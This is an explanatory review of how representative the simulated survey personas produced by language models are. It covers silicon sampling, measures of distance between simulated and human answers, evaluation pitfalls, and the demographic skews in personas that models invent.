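# Representativeness of simulated personas generated by instruction-tuned language models

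## What simulated personas are and what it means for them to be representative

A persona is a description of an invented person that a researcher gives to a language model so that it answers as that person. It can be as short as an age, a sex and a state of residence, or as long as a life story. A model that answers a survey question in that role is a simulated respondent. Silicon sampling means collecting the answers of many simulated respondents to estimate what a real population thinks. It is faster and cheaper than surveying real people, but it only works if the invented people, taken together, resemble that population.

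*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example of a simulated persona, a single man of 27 born in the United States to a family of Chinese ancestry. He has a bachelor's degree from Columbia University and earns $185,000 as a data analyst in Manhattan. He is a liberal, a Democrat and an atheist, plays basketball, practises Mandarin and taps his feet when he concentrates. Census tables can supply a man's age, sex, race and state, but the foot-tapping can only come from the model. Nothing about this man is impossible, and only a whole set of personas can be unrepresentative.

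Social scientists were the first to take up the method. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the term silicon sampling, proposed using simulated respondents to test question wordings before paying human respondents. Companies now use the method too. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors valued the start-up Simile at $2 billion, and that the pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's simulated people to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile itself reports accuracy of 85 to 99%.

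In product testing, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. A language model writes a free-text reaction to a product idea, and software converts the text into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method's ranking of products by purchase intent reached about 90% of the reliability that people show when they take the same survey twice. Political campaigns are also interested in simulated personas. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters. Developers also use personas to make training data, because a model that writes exercises as a nurse and then as a truck driver produces more varied exercises.

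These uses require different levels of accuracy. Researchers can use a skewed sample to look for confusing questions in a pilot, but not to estimate how many patients skip their medicine.

### The two steps: writing personas and answering as them

First, someone writes the personas. The safest source is a survey of real people, with each persona based on one respondent's record. Census data is easier to get, but Li and colleagues point out that it usually gives one attribute at a time, such as the number of people of each age or at each income. A program that draws each attribute separately can produce a person who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance. Li and colleagues therefore start from Census Bureau data that gives age, sex, race and state jointly. A model can then add more details, from an occupation to a free-form biography.

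Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, generate life stories before determining the storytellers' demographics. They prompt a model with "Tell me about yourself" and keep its response. One story comes from a person in their sixties who grew up very poor in the backwoods and on some days had a bowl of Kool-Aid and powdered milk for breakfast. The researchers then have the model answer demographic questions as each storyteller, and match the stories to real people in a survey. They distinguish the risk that the stories feature some groups too often from the risk that they portray a group as a stereotype. Matching addresses over-representation but leaves stereotypes within the stories unchanged.

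Second, a model answers as each persona, and the researcher adds up the answers. The prompt contains the persona, the question and the answer options. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) says that the standard procedure treats each call to the model as one draw from the answers such a person might give. Some researchers count the options the model picks, while others use the probability it assigns to each option. Such choices can change the result. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines several, including the choice of model, the randomness setting and the amount of demographic information in the persona.

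Argyle and colleagues express the two steps in one formula. Write *B* for a person's background and *V* for an answer, such as a vote. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

The first step determines P(B), how common each background is, and the second determines P(V | B), how people with that background answer. A model with no persona in its prompt uses its own P(B), learned from internet text whose writers are not representative of the electorate. Silicon sampling replaces that P(B) with one from a real survey, but this helps only if the model's P(V | B) is accurate.

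An invented example shows how an error can enter at either step. Suppose 40% of a population is poor, and that 70% of poor people and 20% of everyone else struggled to pay a bill last year. The true total is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. If only 20% of the personas are poor, the total falls to 30%. If the share of poor personas is correct but only 45% of them report trouble with bills, the total is also 30%. A researcher who sees only the total cannot tell which error produced it. Redrawing the personas from a census would correct the shortage of poor people, but not the underreporting by poor personas.

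### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues asked whether P(V | B) was good enough in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in real groups of people. They claimed that a model has many biases rather than one, and that the right backstory selects the right bias.

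Three tests gave GPT-3 backstories built from the records of real survey participants. In the first, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged whether lists were written by humans. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the simulated lists to be human. In the second, GPT-3 completed a sentence about how the persona had voted for president. The simulated vote share for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, compared with 40.4% in the survey. For Donald Trump, it was 43.2% compared with 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% compared with 41.2% in 2020. In the third, GPT-3 predicted a person's answer to one question from their answers to eleven others, and the associations between answers were close to those in the human data.

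These results launched the field, but their scope is narrower than the headline suggests. The tests used backstories from real people, so they don't show how representative model-written personas are. The voting backstories also included party and ideology, which largely predict the vote. For strong partisans in 2020, the simulated vote agreed with the real one 97% of the time. For independents, whose votes the model had to predict from the other details, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reasonably reply that independents are hard for anyone to predict, but independents are also the voters a campaign would most like to simulate.

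### How training changes the model that answers

The original GPT-3 was a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text. Given the words so far, a base model assigns a probability to each possible next word. For example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". If the text so far reads like a bitter man's diary, the continuation is likely to be bitter too.

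Few people use base models today. Developers put them through post-training, which turns them into assistants:

- In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good replies.
- In preference tuning, raters compare replies, and developers train the model towards the ones the raters prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually does this through a second model that predicts the raters' scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the pairs of preferred and rejected replies directly.
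- Many recent models then go through further reinforcement learning, often on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

The difference between instruction tuning and preference tuning matters for explaining why personas come out skewed. If an assistant writes only cheerful personas, the model may have copied the style of cheerful example replies during instruction tuning, in which case different examples would help. Or raters may have marked down gloomy replies during preference tuning, in which case new examples alone may not remove the skew. Distinguishing these explanations requires a version of the model saved between the two stages, because comparing the base model with the finished assistant shows only the combined effect of both.

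Papers often use the term "instruction-tuned" loosely. Moon and colleagues, who prefer base models because they find the opinions of tuned ones "highly skewed", count RLHF and DPO as forms of instruction tuning. Li and colleagues describe the Llama models as "purely instruction-tuned", although Meta reports using DPO to train Llama 3.1. A model described as "instruction-tuned" has usually had preference tuning as well.

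### OpinionQA and the question of whose opinions

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared base and tuned models using OpinionQA, a dataset they built from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing panel of US adults. OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers first put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs without giving them a persona. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how far its answers would have to move along the answer scale to match people's, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

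All 60 groups resembled the general public more closely than any of the models did. Tuning also changed which groups a model resembled. OpenAI's base model davinci matched people earning under $30,000 (0.801) more closely than those earning $100,000 or more (0.777). The later model text-davinci-003, which was tuned on human feedback, matched both groups less closely than davinci did, and it was closer to the richer group (0.708) than the poorer one (0.692). It also typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even where real people disagree.

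The study cannot show that preference tuning caused all of this, because it groups models tuned on example replies with models tuned by reinforcement learning in one "human feedback" category. In addition, AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models.

Santurkar and colleagues used personas to steer models towards the views of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, added a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member of the group. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group's views, but they still matched some groups better than others. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether whole distributions of answers matched across topics from guns to privacy, whereas Argyle and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict theirs, mostly tested whether a base model could predict votes from a backstory that named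 a party.

### Five senses of "representative"

Calling a simulated sample "representative" can mean at least five different things. Each meaning compares the sample with a reference population, the real group as a census or survey records it.

1. **The right mix of people.** Each attribute is as common as in the reference population.
2. **The right combinations of attributes.** Age, income, housing and so on go together in the same people as they do in reality.
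3. **The right average answers.**
4. **The right spread of answers.** People disagree as much as they really do.
5. **The right answers within subgroups.** Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, use the term "subgroup fidelity" and include in it the differences between groups.

A sample can satisfy one of these and fail another. Take an invented town of 100 adults, 50 who rent and 50 who own their homes. Half are under 40, and 40 of those 50 young people rent. Asked to rate their finances from 1 to 5, half the renters answer 1 and half answer 3, while half the owners answer 3 and half answer 5, whatever their age. The town's average is 3. Here are four simulated versions of it:

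| Simulated sample | Mix | Combinations | Average | Spread | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and housing drawn separately, so that only 25 young people rent | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong by age |
| Exact copies of the 100 adults, all answering 3 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Exact copies, with the answers of renters and owners swapped | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
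| 100 owners and no renters; 25 answer 1, 50 answer 3, 25 answer 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |

All four match the average exactly, so a company that checks a simulated survey only against a published average would accept them all, including the town with no renters.

Real models make similar errors. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026), a digest of recent work, summarises a test in which Dalloul and Pfeifer asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about expected inflation. The models came within a percentage point of the human average. But 44 to 70% of the human respondents gave answers more than three percentage points away from the most common answer, while almost none of the simulated respondents did.

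The newest results look worst for subgroups. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. That is a demanding comparison, since a company that has replaced its survey with a model would not know the real average, but it still shows that the personas failed to capture how the groups differ. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

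Ratto found that models shrink the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerate them on others. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and five colleagues at Pew found poor estimates overall and especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the Pew study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between subgroups and to make some answers look nearly universal. The same sample can therefore show too much difference between groups and too little within them.

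A simulated sample can give stable results without being representative. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), on the blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes how Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human participants and with 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own results but did not reproduce the human results equally well.

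## How the gap between simulated and real populations is measured

Researchers measure how closely a simulated sample resembles a real population by choosing a reference population, drawing personas to match it, collecting the personas' answers and comparing them with the human answers. The choices at each step can change the result more than switching to a better model does.

The reference population is usually the one sampled by an existing survey. Some groups answer surveys less often than others, so survey organisations give those groups' answers extra weight. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into one benchmark and applies such weights where possible.

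The personas must represent the same people as the survey, which is easy to get wrong. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, used six tick-all-that-apply questions from surveys in the United States, Britain and Germany, but excluded three from the main analysis because of problems with who the personas represented. One survey covered internet users, while the personas represented all British adults. Another covered Great Britain, but 14 of the personas lived in Northern Ireland. Such a mismatch can be mistaken for an error by the model.

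Personas can match individual people or only population totals. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, based each persona on one of 340 people in the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, using that person's age, sex, education, income, party and religion. This let them check each simulated answer against that person's answer. Doudkin's personas matched only population totals, so only totals could be compared. Each set had 500 personas, but each persona had only four attributes, so many were identical and a set contained only 57 to 120 different prompts. A model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so 500 such personas provide much less information than 500 people would.

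### Three ways to collect the answers

The prompts in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) are typical. Each tells the model it is a Baltimore resident answering a local survey, gives one real resident's profile and earlier answers, and asks for short answers to new questions. A researcher can get a distribution of answers from a model in three ways.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the answer options are labelled A to E, the researcher takes the probabilities of those five letters and rescales them to add up to 100%. One call to the model gives the whole distribution. But the reply may not start with a letter, because tuned models often begin with something like "My answer is". Models also tend to favour certain letters or positions in the list, regardless of the option's content.

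**Repeated sampling.** The researcher asks the model many times, or once for each of many personas, and counts the answers. Li and colleagues put each question to each persona once. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models reply in their own words, as in an interview, and used a second model to match each reply to an answer option. This avoids the bias towards certain letters but adds errors in matching replies to options. The second model's agreement with a human expert, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

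**Stated percentages.** The researcher asks the model what percentage of a group would choose each option.

In principle, the first two methods should agree, because a long run of samples at a temperature of 1 reproduces the token probabilities. They diverge when the temperature is lower or the model writes something before its answer. Asking the model to state percentages instead tests what it has learned about a group, much as asking for the population of a country would. Those percentages need not match the answers the model gives when it plays a member of the group.

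Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to compare ways of measuring a model's distribution. They told a model how often the coin landed heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the figure in the prompt. The model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages.

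For opinions, too, the measured gap depended on how the model's answers were collected. Meister and colleagues measured total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. GPT-4's distance from human answers was 0.55 when measured from token probabilities, 0.28 when it wrote 30 answers in a row, and 0.23 when it stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share would produce a distance of 0.36, so GPT-4 was much worse than this baseline by the first method and better by the other two. When stating percentages, all five models in the study had distances between 0.23 and 0.29.

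Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but the disagreement between stated percentages and token probabilities persists in later ones. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B to answer the World Values Survey as people from 66 countries and regions. On 37% of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. The stated percentages were slightly more even than real opinion, while the token probabilities were concentrated on far too few options. Liu and colleagues describe the stated percentages as the model's knowledge and the token probabilities as its behaviour.

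The choice of method can change which of two models looks better. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Olmo 3 32B on questions about the economy. The base model was closer to the human distribution when the models answered as individuals (a distance of 0.27, against 0.43 for the tuned model), but the tuned model was closer when they stated percentages (0.19 against 0.22). Hu and colleagues use token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones, because they consider each method suited to its type of model. That is reasonable for ranking tuned models against each other, but a difference in score between a base model and a tuned one then partly reflects the change of method.

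The largest comparison of methods, *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), uses 32 million simulated answers to political questions from ten open models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. Stated percentages matched the distributions within subgroups well on all four surveys. Token probabilities often did worse, and the researchers advise against using them. Letting the model reason before answering did not reliably help.

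Stated percentages are therefore the best choice for someone who only wants an estimate, but they provide little information about simulated respondents. A company that interviews simulated customers gets individual answers, so it needs to test those answers.

Unusual people also disappear when personas give individual answers. Doudkin had each persona tick the options that applied to it and, in a separate call, state how likely each option was. In the three main surveys, no persona ticked 66 of the 128 options, counting each option once per model. For example, 22.1% of respondents in the real survey had visited an emergency room, but with two of the five models, no simulated American reported a visit. When personas stated likelihoods, every option received a likelihood above zero, but this is a weak test because a likelihood of 1% is enough to pass it.

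### Distances between two sets of answers

Suppose a survey asks "How often do you feel lonely?" on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), with these invented results:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| Simulated respondents | 2% | 18% | 60% | 18% | 2% |

The simulated average of 3.00 is close to the human average of 3.15, but only 2% of simulated respondents answer 5 (always lonely), compared with 15% of humans. In a town of 1,000 adults where 150 are always lonely, the simulation would include 20 such people.

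Three measures quantify the gap between simulated and real populations. Here, pₖ is the share of humans who choose answer k, and qₖ is the share of simulated respondents who choose it.

**Total variation distance** adds up the differences between the shares and halves the sum, because every answer missing from one option is an extra answer at another:

TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here that is ½ × (0.08 + 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.07 + 0.13) = 0.30, so 30% of the answers would have to change. The measure ignores the order of the options, so it suits questions such as which party someone voted for.

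**Wasserstein-1 distance** also counts how far the answers have to move. Write Pₖ and Qₖ for the shares answering k or lower. On a scale with K points,

W₁ = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, summed over k from 1 to K − 1

The shares of people answering at or below 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 10, 30, 60 and 85% in the human data and 2, 20, 80 and 98% in the simulated data. The absolute differences add up to a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.13 = 0.51, so answers would have to move by about half a point on average for the two distributions to match. If a model wrongly moved 10% of people from 5 to 4, total variation distance and Wasserstein-1 would both be 0.10. If it moved them from 5 to 1, total variation distance would still be 0.10, but Wasserstein-1 would be 0.40. Dividing Wasserstein-1 by K − 1, where K is the number of answer options, scales it from 0 to 1. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the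 matching score that Santurkar and colleagues used for OpinionQA.

**The dispersion ratio** compares the spread of the answers:

D = σ(simulated) / σ(human)

The standard deviations are 0.72 and 1.19, so their ratio, D, is about 0.60. Some papers report the ratio of variances instead, which is D squared. This gives 0.36 for the same loss of spread, which makes the loss look worse than it is.

No single measure is enough, as some other simulated samples for the same question show:

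| Simulated sample | Average | Total variation | Wasserstein-1 | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated respondents above | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Everyone answers 3 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 20% give each answer | 3.00 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.18 |
| Human shares in reverse order | 2.85 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The reversed sample has a perfect dispersion ratio even though it shows people as less lonely than they are. Giving every answer an equal share uses no information about loneliness, yet it comes closer to the real answers than the simulated respondents do on both distances, because real answers to this question are spread fairly evenly. A distance should therefore be compared with the distance for an uninformed guess. The SimBench score includes this comparison by assigning a score of zero to equal shares.

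Liu and colleagues found that when they gave OLMo no persona, Mongolia was the second-closest match to its stated percentages among 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Both the model's percentages and Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options.

Huang and Lee's results show why it helps to report several measures. On a five-point question about whether vaccines are safe, 70% of real respondents agreed, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. All of GPT-5.4-mini's simulated respondents agreed, while 34% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's disagreed. Gemini 3 Flash's average response almost exactly matched that of the real respondents, and its dispersion ratio was about 0.95, but 63% of its simulated respondents gave the same answer and only 1% were neutral. Its Wasserstein-1 distance was 0.38, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini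 and 0.56 for Claude.

Huang and Lee also fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same six facts about each person. This model's distance was only 0.16, but its dispersion ratio was about 0.84. Any method that gives each person their most likely answer loses some spread, because people with the same background still disagree. A ratio slightly below 1 therefore doesn't indicate a problem specific to language models, but GPT-5.4-mini's ratio of about 0.51 is much lower than this effect can explain.

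These distances are hard to turn into practical advice, so Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, convert error into a number of people. A simulator is worth r respondents if it is as accurate, on average, as a survey of r people chosen at random:

r = V / G, where V = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) and G = Σ (pₖ − qₖ)², each averaged over many questions

V measures how much one random person's answer varies, and G is the simulator's squared error. For the loneliness question, V is 0.775 and G is 0.119. If every question had these values, the simulated sample would be about as informative as answers from 6.5 real people (V divided by G).

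Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models on 961 questions from older surveys, mostly by asking the models to state what percentage of people would choose each answer. The models' estimates were as accurate as surveys of between 6 and 23 people. GPT-6 Astra matched a survey of 21 people, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best model, matched one of 23. On a question that splits 60 to 40, a survey of 23 people typically misses the true percentage by about ten points.

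Even a perfect simulator would not score zero on these distances, because both samples are finite. Readers therefore need a baseline to tell whether a distance reflects a poor simulation or a small sample. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. Ahnert and colleagues repeatedly sampled a third of the human respondents to estimate how close a simulation could be expected to get.

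All of these measures assess one question at a time, but many studies examine how answers to different questions are related, such as whether lonely people sleep badly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) point out in *Plausible but Not Valid* that if simulated answers have the right averages but the wrong relations between questions, researchers can find effects that do not exist.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) score overall distributions, relations between variables and individual people separately. They used a South Korean survey on beliefs about COVID-19. Asking about one claim at a time reproduced the relations between people's characteristics and their ability to tell true claims from false ones fairly well (0.80, where 1 is perfect). Asking about all the claims at once, with five real respondents as examples, scored only 0.51 on those relations but produced a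 distribution of that ability twice as close to the human one.

### Measuring the text of a persona

A life story written by a model has no answer options to count, so researchers measure the text in other ways.

Sentiment tools score a text from −1 for very negative to +1 for very positive. Some, such as VADER, use a list of positive and negative words with a few rules, while others use a neural network. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds to personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, and to self-descriptions by 126 people who answered the same six questions. On the neural network's scale, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and the human texts 0.48.

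Sentiment tools measure the tone of a text, not the events it describes. A tool would probably rate the invented sentence "Losing our house showed me how strong my family is, and I am grateful for every day" as more positive than "The bus was late again and I hate this rain," although the first describes a far worse event. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found this pattern in model-written personas, where struggle is told as a story of resilience and the cheerful tone hides it. A high score alone therefore does not show whether hardship is absent or the persona is upbeat about it.

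The log-odds test finds words that mark one group of texts. It compares how often a word appears in two groups and allows for how common the word is overall. Suppose the word appears c₁ times among the N₁ words of the first group and c₂ times among the N₂ words of the second. In a background collection of P words, it appears p times. The score is

δ = [log((c₁ + p) / (N₁ + P − c₁ − p)) − log((c₂ + p) / (N₂ + P − c₂ − p))] / √(1/(c₁ + p) + 1/(c₂ + p))

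The numerator is the difference between the groups, and the denominator shrinks the scores of rare words, whose counts could easily differ by chance. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count a word as distinctive if δ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose "resilience" appears 60 times in 10,000 words about Black personas and 10 times in 10,000 words about white ones, with the two groups together as the background. Then δ is about 3.4, so the word is distinctive of the Black personas. "Resilience" was also distinctive of Black personas in the study's actual data.

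The test shows only differences between the two groups. If a model never mentions eviction in any persona, the word "eviction" distinguishes neither group, however common eviction is in reality. Finding a hardship that is missing from every persona requires human-written texts as one of the groups.

A more direct method is to count themes, for example how many personas mention debt, job loss, illness or bereavement. Human self-descriptions written to the same instructions are a better comparison for these counts than survey figures for how many people have experienced each hardship, because people who describe themselves in a few paragraphs leave out most of their troubles. Alternatively, the researcher can ask each persona directly whether it is in debt and compare the answers with the survey figures.

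Someone still has to decide what counts as a mention. A keyword search for "debt" finds "I finally paid off my debt" but misses "we eat less at the end of the month". Human coders read the texts and apply written definitions. Two coders label some of the same texts separately, and their level of agreement shows whether the definitions are clear. Human coding is slow, so it usually covers only a sample, but it is the best way to catch hardship that a persona describes cheerfully or only implies.

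### How a good score can mislead

**Accuracy rewards the most common answer.** Accuracy, meaning how often simulated respondents give the same answer as the real people they are based on, can be highest for the least realistic sample. Suppose the personas contain no clue about who is lonely. Respondents who all answer 3 would be right 30% of the time, compared with about 27% for the simulated respondents in the example, whose answers have a narrow spread, and 22.5% for a sample with exactly the human distribution.

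*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found the same problem with 10,000 answers from the World Values Survey. GPT-4o predicted 52.8% of the answers correctly, compared with 52.6% for always guessing the most common answer to each question. Guessing the most common answer in the person's country was correct 63.2% of the time. This method beat all sixteen models in the study, including those that Ziaei trained on the survey, even though it removes all disagreement within a country.

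Measures that correct for chance can also mislead. Huang and Lee asked about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety and found that a formal, survey-style prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's chance-corrected agreement with individuals but moved the overall distribution further from the human one. Agreement rose because the spread and average of the model's answers changed, while the errors did not shrink.

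A simulated population can match the real one's overall percentages even if its personas of poor people don't answer as poor people do. In the earlier example of a town of renters and owners, swapping the two groups' answers left the overall percentages unchanged.

Doudkin tested whether personas were needed by asking the same models, without any persona, what percentage of the population would tick each option. In the three main surveys, these estimates were off by 6.27 percentage points on average. Panels of 500 personas who ticked options were off by 12.39 points and did worse than the plain question in all nine comparisons. Personas who stated likelihoods instead were off by 5.34 points once the likelihoods respected the limit on how many options a person could tick, but they beat the plain question in only four of the nine. So a company can match a published survey closely without simulating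 any respondents. Doudkin has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, which makes this criticism of how they are usually tested more credible.

For a harder test, Doudkin calculated unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups in an American survey and had two models answer as members of those groups. Even with the better of the two methods, the personas were off by 7.65 points on average, while using the national figures for every group was off by 7.00. In a follow-up with thirty more groups, the models predicted fairly well which groups would be above or below average on an option, but their percentages were still less accurate than the national figures. Comparing totals would have shown neither that the personas carried some information about group differences nor how inaccurate that information was.

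Bang and colleagues found that, even with newer models, simulating sixteen personas was not consistently better than asking a model for the percentages directly.

**The model may have seen the survey.** Hu and colleagues argue that this risk is small for their benchmark because its data is mostly in specialist file formats, and a model would have to combine thousands of individual records to work out a group's percentages. But the percentages for well-known surveys also appear in reports and news articles. In Bang and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. They take this difference as a possible sign of memorisation.

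Asking a model to recite a survey's results does not establish whether it has memorised them. Doudkin's models declined, but they may still have used remembered figures as a starting point. Testing models on new questions is a better safeguard. Bang and colleagues collected 250 poll questions asked in October and November 2026, after all sixteen models had finished training. On these questions, the models' answers were as informative as a sample of 7 to 49 people, and the models ranked in almost the same order as before. Memorisation may therefore inflate scores on particular surveys without explaining why some models are better than others.

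Ahnert and colleagues note that treating survey answers as the truth ignores the errors people make in surveys. People may not admit to loneliness, debt or prejudice, even in an anonymous questionnaire. Suppose 20% of people are always lonely but only 15% say so. A simulated sample in which 15% say so matches the survey but underestimates loneliness, so whether it succeeds depends on which of the two the researcher wanted to know. A sample in which 2% say so is wrong either way, and its true error is 18 percentage points, not the 13 measured against the survey. When people under-report a problem and the model reports it even less, comparing the model with the survey understates the model's error. The distances above ignore direction, so testing for this pattern requires a signed measure of whether answers move towards the more flattering option.

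The format of a survey also affects people's answers. People tick fewer items on a list than they confirm when asked about each item in turn. Doudkin notes that such differences can reach several percentage points, about as large as some of the effects in the study.

Someone who answers 3 today may answer 4 in two weeks, so no simulation should be expected to match individuals perfectly. Ziaei cites a study by Park and colleagues, who built simulated people from two-hour interviews. These matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If the participants repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulated people would have got 68% right. A relative score of 85% is much easier to reach than 85% of answers correct, and marketers do not always specify which one they mean.

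The answers of whole populations also shift between surveys, but by less than the error in simulations. Bang and colleagues looked at 44 poll questions that a pollster repeated within five weeks. The earlier result predicted the later one as well as a new survey of 286 people would have. The models, which had no recent results, did as well as surveys of 18 to 86 people would have.

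## Which kinds of people models invent

When a prompt asks for a person but gives no age, sex, race or job, the model fills them in. The model, rather than a survey or census, therefore determines the mix of people in the sample. That mix is usually much narrower than a real population, but the most common kind of person varies with the model and the prompt.

### People invented from personality questionnaires

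Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models only a person's answers to a personality questionnaire. Its 24 yes-or-no questions cover four scales, with six questions each: extraversion, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low moods), psychoticism, and a "lie" scale meant to identify people who claim never to have done anything wrong. For each of 826 completed questionnaires, the models described someone who might have given those answers, including their age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location. The results barely changed across ten runs with each model.

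| Model | Women | White | Conservative | Agnostic | LGBTQ+ | LGBTQ+ at maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 0% | 91% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 0.1% | 85% | 30% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 0.6% | 99.9% | 3% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 33% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 43% | 37% | 0.02% | 3% |

All five models received the same questionnaires, but the share of women among their personas ranged from 0 to 91%, so the differences must come from the models. In all five, the personas' average age was between 28 and 32, and most lived in large American cities and worked in fields such as finance, technology, design, research or health care. None of the personas were Muslim or Jewish. Claude had the smallest share of white personas, but most of its non-white personas were Asian and none were Black.

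The researchers then changed the answers to give every questionnaire the highest possible psychoticism score, leaving the other scales unchanged. Psychologists associate high psychoticism scores with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of LGBTQ+ personas rose from 30% to 94% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 99% for Claude. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to being LGBTQ+, and they warn that the models may be treating these identities as pathological.

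The wording of the questions suggests a milder explanation, that the models may have matched unconventional answers to a stereotype of unconventional people. A person with the maximum score thinks marriage is old-fashioned and should be done away with, and prefers going their own way to following rules. Either way, changing at most six answers per questionnaire replaced almost the whole population. Maximizing neuroticism had a smaller effect. For example, it raised the share of women among Claude's personas from 88% to 98%.

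Checking the personas' personalities would not have revealed any of this, because when they retook the original questionnaire, their scores were close to the ones they started from. The models did tone down extremes. Personas built from questionnaires with a psychoticism score of 6 out of 6 averaged only about 4.1 on the retest.

Comparing these personas with a census has limited value because GPT-4o, rather than real people, filled in the questionnaires. It did so for an earlier study that simulated Spanish university students, about four-fifths of them women, with an average age of about 19. The answers were also implausibly virtuous, averaging 5.9 out of 6 on the lie scale. Personas based on students should be young, and a shortage of conservatives might be partly accurate too. But the personas were about ten years older than the students, and three of the five models invented more men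 than women. The personas are therefore better evidence of how the models differ from each other than of how far each one is from a national population.

### Workers in 41 occupations

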